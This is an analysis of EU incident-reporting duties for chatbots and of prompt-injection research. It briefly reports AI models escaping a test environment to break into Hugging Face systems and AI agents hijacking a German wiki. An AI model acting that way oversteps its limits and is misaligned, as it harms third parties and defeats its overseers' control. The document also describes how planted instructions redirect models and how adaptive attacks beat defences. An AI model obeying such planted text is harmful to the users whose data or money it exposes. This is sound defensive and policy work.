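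### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

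The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the term broadly, including misclassifications, drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Nearly any chatbot fault could qualify, so the deciding factor is how serious the consequences are.

The draft sets a fairly high threshold for those consequences. Harm to health is serious if, for example, it is life-threatening, requires a hospital stay or causes a psychological illness that prevents normal daily activities. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. A disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, it destroys patient records that nobody can reliably restore.

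The Commission counts an infringement of fundamental rights as a serious incident only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. This is narrower than the Act's wording, which omits the word "serious" for fundamental rights and could be read literally to make every small breach of data protection law reportable. Privacy and data protection are fundamental rights, so a leak of several hundred thousand private chatbot conversations might be a serious incident. Showing one customer another customer's address probably is not.

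Stolen money is harder to classify. If a chatbot sends a customer to a fake payment page and she loses €3,000, she has lost property in the everyday sense, but the draft's tests are written for damaged objects, which have repair costs and a purchase price. The Commission could usefully clarify in the final version whether stolen money counts, since fraud is one of the more likely results of an attack on a shop's chatbot.

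### The test for causation

According to the draft, an incident caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred in the form it did without the incident. The provider does not have to be certain of this, only to find it more likely than not. An incident can also cause harm indirectly, through a person's decision. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and a patient is harmed because a doctor relies on the analysis.

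The Commission limits this test to systems that people use as intended or misuse in reasonably foreseeable ways. Harm from a user's own unexpected error does not count. Users predictably ask general chatbots about symptoms and medicines, so a provider could not easily dismiss such questions as unexpected use. Prompt injection is also foreseeable by now, although the draft discusses users' mistakes rather than attacks by outsiders.

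Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for focusing on single systems and single failures, with one cause for each harm. The objection is sound for the test itself. Suppose a customer's AI assistant and a shop's chatbot both accept a forged invoice, and either mistake alone would have led to the payment. The customer would still have lost the money if only one system had made the mistake, so under a literal reading of the test, neither system caused the loss.

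As far as official listings show, the draft is not yet final. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that already includes the AI Act's new dates.

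### Article 73 and high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) in the member state where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that does not yet know enough can send an incomplete report first.

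Deployers have a smaller role than providers. For example, a recruitment agency that uses a high-risk chatbot to screen applicants must tell the provider immediately if it identifies a serious incident, and then tell the importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the agency must take over the provider's reporting duties. An agency that only rents the chatbot may know little about how it works, so it would be wise to agree on an emergency contact with the provider beforehand.

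Providers must also investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the draft, alterations include software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. The rule can conflict with the need to stop an attack quickly, since a chatbot's vendor would want to add a filter or switch off a tool within minutes. To reduce the conflict, the vendor can save the model version, system prompt and logs, inform the authorities, and then make the change.

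Failure to report can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Latham & Watkins.

### What an ordinary chatbot's operator owes

The furniture shop's chatbot normally falls outside Article 73 because it is not high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. A chatbot that answers questions about deliveries meets neither condition. In July 2026 the European Union added that systems used solely for user assistance, convenience or similar purposes are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A chatbot that explains a lift's control panel would therefore not become high-risk simply because the lift is a regulated product.

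General chatbots are less certain to escape high-risk classification. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose AI system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials suggest that such uses are feasible. A vendor that advertises its chatbot for "any office task" and excludes recruitment only in its terms of service could therefore be providing a high-risk system.

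A customer can also turn an ordinary chatbot into a high-risk system. If the furniture shop reconfigures its chatbot to rank job applicants, the shop becomes the provider of that system. The original provider must then supply documentation, information about known failures and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change the chatbot into a high-risk system.

The shop's chatbot also falls outside the AI Act's reporting duty for the most capable models, because that duty applies to the model's provider. Article 50(1) still requires the chatbot's provider to design the system so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. Gardhouse and colleagues list the transparency duties of deployers, which cover emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes, but not ordinary chat.

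But the shop may itself be the provider. It is if an agency built the chatbot for the shop and the shop put it into service under its own name. If the shop subscribes to a vendor's standard chatbot under the vendor's brand, the vendor is the provider. In either case, it is sensible to keep a clear notice at the start of the chat. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) may clarify the details once they formally apply. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until it had all the translations.

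Deployers must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since July 2026, the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level.

### What the July 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were late. Sources differ on when incident reporting starts because the regulation did not amend Article 73. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, when the AI Act generally began to apply. Latvijas Banka gives the postponed dates.

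Both have a basis in the text. The legislators did not postpone Chapter IX of the Act, which contains Article 73. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the legislators postponed the Chapter III rules that define those systems. No system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so providers have nothing to report under Article 73 before then. Latvijas Banka's dates therefore apply in practice.

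Some high-risk chatbots will remain outside Article 73 even then. The Act applies to a system put on the market before the relevant date only once its provider significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment chatbot released in early 2027 could stay exempt for years, but might lose the exemption if its provider replaced the underlying model.

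The amendments also changed who receives the reports. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. It is also responsible for systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT fits both descriptions. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and some systems used by financial institutions or law enforcement.

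Providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office must report serious incidents to it instead of to national authorities. This is simpler for a vendor with users in 27 countries. The AI Office must forward the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is located. The new provision does not mention the country where the harm occurred. If a chatbot from a provider based in Ireland harms someone in Portugal, the Portuguese authority may have to learn about it from the AI Office or the Irish authority under their general duty to cooperate.

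For these systems the AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and order a company to keep its records. It can also accept binding commitments, impose fines, and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to comply. National authorities can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to answer. The rules for these investigations are still in draft, as the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) shows.

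National authorities usually supervise a small vendor that builds a chatbot on another company's model. They also usually supervise a shop that uses a model company's chatbot, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

### Article 55 and the most capable models

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A model belongs to this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The large models behind the best-known chatbots are likely to qualify.

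"Without undue delay" is vague, and the definition of a serious incident mentions AI systems but not models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the Act, fills both gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Code sets a deadline of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to people's health or rights, to property, or to the environment. The table adds the Code's other deadlines for a first report, from Commitment 9.

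| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

After the first report, companies that follow the Code send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A provider that has not signed the Code must still report but has to decide for itself what counts as "undue" delay.

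The AI Act comes closest to cybersecurity law in the five-day deadline, which covers events such as the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt yet. The European Commission has published a separate template for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to report when they are unsure whether they have to.

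### Incidents without a clear deadline

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' cybersecurity skills when the models got out of the test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under Article 55 but that future ones may not be.

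The Next Web points out that Article 55 applies once a provider places a model on the market, but OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exception applies when a model escapes a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Treating an escape as real-world testing would fit the exception's purpose, since the people affected face the same risk whether or not the company meant to involve them. However, the wording more naturally describes tests that a company plans, and some lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the Act needs an update.

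OpenAI also filed a report after its AI agents hijacked a German wiki. Nobody stole anything and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. None would clearly apply to a published prompt injection attack that had not yet harmed anyone, either. But if the affected chatbot is in a covered product and a malicious actor has used the attack, the Cyber Resilience Act requires an early warning within 24 hours, even without harm.

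Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the affair as the first test of how the Commission would enforce the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December, and that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Any decision should help show how far Article 55 reaches.

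### When compliance with one law counts under another

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. A high-risk chatbot app would therefore have to meet the security requirements of both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the app is deemed to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity rules if the app and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the app's EU declaration of conformity shows that it achieves the level of security Article 15 requires. In July 2026 the European Union repeated this rule in Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it more visible, without meaning to change it.

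Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act helps only some providers comply with Article 15 of the AI Act. A recruitment chatbot that runs purely in a browser is usually not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, so its provider cannot use Article 12 and must satisfy Article 15 directly. Article 12 also covers only cybersecurity, so a secure chatbot that regularly misreads applicants' qualifications still fails the accuracy requirement. Article 12 does not exempt anyone from reporting incidents.

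The security part of Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists threats that providers should address where appropriate, such as poisoned training data, deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this list does not suit AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with limited supervision. The list focuses on tampering at particular points, but an attacker can lead an agent through a series of individually harmless actions that together cause damage.

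They see similar problems in the rest of Article 15. Accuracy has to be measured against a correct answer, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and there may be no single correct decision. Consistency does not help much, because engineers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time. Robustness fits best, but the Act describes it mainly in terms of technical faults, backups and fail-safe plans, and an agent that pursues its goal by unacceptable means may have no technical fault.

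These criticisms are convincing on accuracy but only partly convincing on security. The general duty of resilience is broad enough to cover prompt injection, however it is classified under the list, so gaps in the list need not limit the duty. A more practical weakness is that Article 15 binds the provider, although the deployer often decides which tools and data an agent may use. Gardhouse and colleagues note that deployers' performance duties amount to little more than monitoring and keeping logs. The Cyber Resilience Act's risk assessment, which must consider what an attacker could do with the whole product, may protect an agent better than Article 15's list.

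Under Article 73(9) of the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system listed in Annex III needs to report only infringements of fundamental rights, and not other serious incidents, if it already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. The European Commission's draft guidance applies this to critical infrastructure under NIS2, for example, and to financial companies under DORA. If a bank's AI system for assessing borrowers fails, the bank reports the failure under DORA. It reports under the AI Act only if, say, the system has been rejecting people from certain neighbourhoods.

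The draft does not settle whether reports under the Cyber Resilience Act count as equivalent. It says only that they may overlap with AI Act reports, as may reports under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and that an explanation will follow. They are probably not equivalent, because a Cyber Resilience Act report describes a flaw or a security incident in a product and need not mention anyone's injuries. In any case, Article 73(9) does not apply to reports under Article 55.

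Some of the promised explanation may come in joint guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. According to the European Commission's minutes, *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), work began in November 2025 with a meeting between the Cyber Resilience Act's expert group and the EU's AI Board, which represents the member states. At a second joint meeting, on 20 May 2026, the Commission presented draft questions and answers on security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting. It tentatively aimed to adopt the guidance by the end of 2026. Some participants also asked for guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act relates to NIS2. A vendor with both an app and a hosted service would need that guidance just as much.

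### One attack under every law

Suppose a large EU-based vendor has developed a model with systemic risk, which it offers in a phone app and sells businesses access to as a cloud service. At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, its engineers become reasonably certain that an attacker has used planted instructions to copy 30,000 conversations from app users and business accounts. They block the attack on Wednesday. On 18 January the vendor learns that the attacker blackmailed a user with what she had told the chatbot about her health, and that she is in hospital with a serious psychological illness.

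The table assumes that the vendor follows the Code of Practice. The details of each report come from the articles named in the first column and from the Code.

| Law | What triggers the report | Who receives it | Deadline | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | A malicious actor has exploited a flaw in the app | The coordinating CSIRT and ENISA | Early warning by 9 a.m. on 12 January; notification by 9 a.m. on 14 January; final report by 27 January | The product, the flaw and the attack; measures by the vendor and users; later, severity and the fix |
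| NIS2, Article 23 | An attacker has compromised data in the cloud service | The CSIRT or authority of the supervising country | Early warning by 9 a.m. on 12 January; notification by 9 a.m. on 14 January; final report within a month of the notification | Suspected malice and effects in other countries; severity and impact; later, the likely cause and remedies |
| GDPR, Article 33 | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The data protection authority | 9 a.m. on 14 January | Kinds and approximate numbers of people and records; likely consequences; measures; a contact |
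| GDPR, Article 34 | A breach likely to create a high risk for people | The people affected | Without undue delay | What happened, likely consequences and measures, in plain language |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, then serious harm to health | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 16 January for the breach; 2 February for the harm | The harm, the chain of events, the model's role, causes and corrective measures |
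| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The AI Office, because the vendor made both model and system | None in January 2027; under the later rules, 2 February | The system, the harm, the likely causal link, the risk assessment and corrective action |

The vendor's security team can prepare most of the first week's reports from the same facts, but each authority needs a different selection. The CSIRT needs to know how the planted instruction worked, while the data protection authority mainly needs to know whose conversations leaked and what they contained. Figures may also differ between reports because the vendor knows more on Thursday than it did on Tuesday. The vendor should record when it established each fact, so that a corrected figure does not look like an attempt to mislead.

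The vendor is most likely to miss the harm to the user's health. A security team can see copied conversations in its logs, but it learns that the user is in hospital only if she, her family or the police tell the company. Her complaint may go to customer support, where staff need to recognise that it concerns the same attack. Under the Commission's draft test, the leak would count as a cause of her illness if she would probably not have fallen ill without it, even though a blackmailer acted in between. That draft concerns Article 73, but a provider would have little reason to use a stricter test for Article 55.

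The vendor's business customers may also have to report. For its own app, the vendor is normally the "controller" under the GDPR because it decides how and why personal data is used. For business accounts, it normally processes data on its customers' behalf, so it must inform them of a personal data breach without undue delay, and each must then decide whether to notify its data protection authority. The furniture shop could therefore have a 72-hour deadline under the GDPR even if it has no duties under NIS2 or the Cyber Resilience Act and its chatbot is not high-risk. For many small businesses, a GDPR notification is the report they are most likely to have to file after an attack on a chatbot.

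### The plan for a single entry point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part about AI became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Another part, about data and cybersecurity, would create a single entry point for incident reports. A company would submit the details of an incident once, through a service run by ENISA, which would pass them to the authorities that need them. The authorities would keep their existing powers, and each law would still define what must be reported.

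The proposal covers reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, and the EU's rules on electronic identification and on the resilience of critical entities. Under the GDPR, companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to create a high risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. ENISA would draw on its experience with the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting platform to build the entry point. A manufacturer's report of a severe incident under that Act could also count as its NIS2 report if it contained the necessary information.

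The proposal's list does not include AI Act reports, so the vendor in the example could combine its NIS2 and GDPR reports but would still have to report separately to the AI Office. Including at least the Code's five-day reports on cybersecurity breaches would save vendors some work and help authorities see that several reports concern the same event, since reports on one attack share many facts. One reason to leave AI Act reports out is that the AI Office needs to know how a model contributed to harm, and a form designed for network outages would capture that badly, but a single service can offer different forms.

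Companies cannot use the entry point yet. The proposal would add it to NIS2, which legislators have not yet amended. It would give ENISA about eighteen months after the law enters into force to get the service ready.

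## What security tests show about finding and fixing model flaws

The vulnerability handling duties in the Cyber Resilience Act suit flaws that engineers can identify, reproduce, fix and then regard as closed, such as a missing check in a shop's order page. They suit prompt injection poorly, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. In 2025 and 2026, researchers attacked language models hundreds of thousands of times in controlled tests. Their results suggest that manufacturers can limit what planted instructions achieve but cannot yet reliably remove the weakness from the model.

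### Instructions and data in one stream

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with an older attack on websites. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote it in December 2025. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into an ordinary field, such as a search box, and a carelessly written website passes them to its database, which carries them out. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's words to the database separately, so the database cannot treat anything the visitor types as a command.

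A language model receives instructions and outside text in one stream, and it predicts the next piece of text from everything in that stream, including the markers meant to separate the parts. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The designer should therefore limit the model's privileges, so that when it processes text from a stranger, it has no more than the stranger has. For example, a chatbot should not be able to issue refunds while it is reading public reviews. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

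This argument explains why nobody has a complete fix, but it does not prove that attacks will always succeed often enough to matter. A model without a firm boundary could still become reliable enough that attackers give up. Only tests can show how close current models are to that level of reliability.

### Whether one attack is one flaw

The security firm Gray Swan ran a large public competition with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In each scenario, a model worked on a harmless task, such as sorting emails, and the attacker controlled one piece of text that the model would read. An attack normally counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer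 gave the user no hint of it.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times and broke every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025. The organisers had switched off extended reasoning for most models, which may have made some of them easier to attack.

The results also show how hard it is to decide what counts as one flaw. One group of 63 almost identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A manufacturer could document these as one vulnerability or as 63. It would be more practical to record the effect, for example that text in a review can trigger the refund tool, and keep the individual attacks as evidence. Engineers can test for an effect and block it even if they don't know every wording that produces it.

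Models from different companies can also share flaws. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 collected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model, though attacks collected from the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A developer may therefore learn about a flaw in its own chatbot from a report about a competitor's.

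### An attack that works once in 200 tries

Because a model's answers vary, reproducing a flaw means estimating how often it occurs. Even in the competition, successful attacks did not always work again when rerun on the same model.

Suppose a chatbot service has a million uses a day, and an attack using planted text succeeds once in every 200 times the chatbot reads that text. If the chatbot read the text in every use, the attack would succeed about 5,000 times a day. Usually only a small share of uses involve the text. If one in a thousand does, the chatbot reads it 1,000 times a day and the attack succeeds about five times.

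When a researcher reports an attack that works on 0.5% of tries, an engineer who tries to reproduce it may stop too soon and wrongly reject the report. If each try is independent, the chance that *n* tries all fail is 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>. The engineer therefore has only a 5% chance of seeing a success in ten tries. The chance rises to 63% with 200 tries and 95% with about 600.

Confirming a fix takes more work. If the vendor retrains the model and the attack then fails 600 times in a row, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below 0.5%, the rate before retraining. To show that the rate has fallen at least tenfold, the engineer needs about 6,000 straight failures. Even then, if the true rate is one in 2,000, the attack will succeed about once every two days at 1,000 attempts a day. A vendor can automate 6,000 tries, but a small developer that pays for each call to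 a rented model may hesitate.

The best model in the competition also had a rate of one in 200, but this was an average over thousands of different attacks, most of which never worked. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the successful attacks worked again when the researchers reran them. A vendor that knows only its average rate may therefore underestimate its worst flaw a hundredfold.

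### Repairs inside the model and outside it

Developers have proposed many defences against prompt injection, and most did well in their developers' tests. In a 2025 evaluation by Nasr and colleagues, attackers who adjusted their approach after each failure beat twelve of these defences. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a similar evaluation by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks bypassed all eight defences with success rates above 50%. The original tests used fixed lists of attacks, so they measured little more than resistance to attacks the developers already had.

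Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested newer models. They built 100 scenarios in which a model had to complete an ordinary task with tools, while the attacker had to make it use an unrelated tool in exactly the specified way. Sixteen cooperating AI agents looked for a successful attack on each scenario, with up to 320 tries in total. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models, withstood the attack in 66 scenarios. The other six, including the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, withstood it in one to ten.

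The results depended heavily on the number of tries and the strength of the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 tries in 87 scenarios, and weaker Gemini models acting as attackers hardly ever broke it within that limit. A vendor that had tested only with those weaker models could have declared the problem fixed, but a stronger attacker would still have broken the same product. A model's test result therefore needs to include the date, the attacker and the number of tries.

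Some conditions of the experiment made attacks easier. The researchers had switched off Google's protections around its models, and the requested actions were mostly harmless, which made the attacks harder to recognize. In a smaller comparison with those protections on, a related attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. In the main test, the same model had resisted in only one of 100 scenarios. The comparison does not show how much the protections contributed to this difference, because it used different scenarios and a different attacker, which had far fewer tries.

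*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence for protection outside the model. It covers nine defence set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive AI attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works best when developers can specify what to block, such as a password. A filter that recognises an unjustified refund is harder to write.

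Developers can check each tool request against a policy before the application carries it out. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines Progent, a system that does this, and reports that it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to the defence did no better. This result is encouraging but narrow, because the researchers wrote that attack by hand and used a relatively weak open-weight model.

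A manufacturer that has to remedy a model flaw "without delay" should therefore usually start with a control in ordinary code outside the model. Retraining can reduce the number of successful attacks, but such a control can rule out a particular consequence of an attack, and engineers can test it like any other code.

### The figures in vendors' system cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table gives figures from 2026. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from the technology news site VentureBeat, and the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The GPT-6 figures come from 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

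| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, 200 tries | No attack succeeded |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a computer screen | 17.8% success on one try and 78.6% by the 200th; 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 tries | 5.5% success |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's general test, 15 tries | 2.0% success |
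| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browser agents, 129 scenarios | No attack succeeded |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | Planted instructions | Robustness score of 97.13% |
| GPT-6 Luna (October) | Planted instructions | Robustness score of 95.80% |

These numbers are not comparable across companies, because each company used its own attacks and counting method. Even for a single model, the setting can matter more than anything else, as the two rows for Opus 4.6 show. Those rows also show that tries are not independent, because if each try against the screen-operating agent had a separate 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries instead of 200. Probably some tasks were easy to attack, while almost no attack worked on others.

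GPT-6 Sol also scored 99.99% on a test of whether it prioritizes the right instructions. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, considers the lower score on planted instructions more important for agents that process outside content. The same applies to any chatbot that reads emails, reviews or web pages.

The result for Opus 5 browser agents is the strongest evidence against the NCSC's pessimism. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder called this a big deal because OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. But if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that browser agents meet, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The scenarios also came from the company that made the model.

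Kurakin and colleagues published their results four months later. They did not test Claude or GPT models, so their results do not contradict Anthropic's figures, but the results do give a reason for caution. Recent Gemini models had scored below 1% when researchers reused attacks from Gray Swan's competition, yet every Gemini model in the new test failed in at least a third of the scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise states that the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, meaning the tests could no longer reveal much. In response, OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models so that the company could fix weaknesses before wider release.

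Both companies released newer models in November 2026, and the trend is clearly towards fewer successful attacks. The NCSC's view still holds for the purposes of a manufacturer's risk assessment, because no published test justifies giving a model unrestricted access to payments or private files on the assumption that it will ignore every planted instruction.

### CVE numbers, bug bounties and flaw reports

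A CVE number identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The CVE Program authorises companies and other organisations to assign the numbers, and a large vendor usually decides whether flaws in its own products get one. The program's rules do not let these organisations refuse a number merely because a product is a cloud service or uses AI. The decision depends mainly on whether the flaw lets someone break a security policy, for example by reading another user's data.

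Model flaws tend to receive vulnerability numbers when they cause a security failure in a particular product, as EchoLeak did in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A number for the general tendency of models to follow planted text would be much less useful, because users could not update to a version without that tendency. Some registers instead record test results for the model itself. An entry from AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b passed 253 of 256 tries in one prompt injection test. A pass rate suits models because they can fail on some tries and not others, but a chatbot's maker cannot tell from it whether its own product is in danger.

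Bug bounty programmes make a similar distinction. When Google announced a separate programme for AI products in October 2025, it offered rewards for attacks that leak data or trigger unauthorised actions, but excluded jailbreaks and objectionable content. Microsoft has excluded prompt injection that has no security effect on anyone but the attacker. These exclusions roughly match the narrower reading of the Cyber Resilience Act, under which a jailbreak is a vulnerability only if it gives access to something the product was protecting.

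Companies have become more willing to pay for reports of prompt injection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week public bounty for planted instructions that work against agents in commercial use. Gray Swan runs the bounty, and Reflection and other leading developers sponsor it. The targets include the software around the models, so the results should be more useful to manufacturers than a score for a model alone.

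*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a reporting system for AI with a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that legally protect researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to send one report to every developer it may concern. The paper's definition of "flaws" includes harmful behaviour that is not a security problem.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers only part of this, since its disclosure duties apply only to vulnerabilities and it gives researchers no legal protection. It also does not require a finder's report to reach all the developers who use the same model. This last omission is the most serious for chatbots, given the results on attacks that work across models. Sharing reports more widely does carry a risk, since more people would know about an attack that nobody has fixed.

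### What the standards ask for

European standards could set how much testing is enough, but the relevant ones are either general or unfinished. The NCSC's advice follows TS 104 223, a specification for AI security from the standards body ETSI. The specification calls for developers to test models and systems before release, publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and supply security updates where possible, or have another plan for reducing the risk where not. It also recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and testing its security again. These provisions suit model flaws because they allow for flaws that cannot be patched. However, the specification is voluntary, and following it does not give a product the presumption of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act.

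The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 40000-1-3, a vulnerability handling standard for the Cyber Resilience Act. It broadly follows the international process of receiving a report, verifying it, developing a remedy, releasing it and following up. Because the draft is meant for all kinds of products, a chatbot's maker will probably have to decide how many attempts are needed to verify a report and how low the attack's success rate must be for a fix to count as a remedy.

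Another draft, prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems, supports Article 15 of the AI Act. It covers AI-specific threats, such as poisoned training data and manipulated inputs, and has providers choose controls according to the risk. It is written for high-risk systems, but the maker of a shop chatbot could also use it as a checklist.

### The argument that language models are a bad security norm

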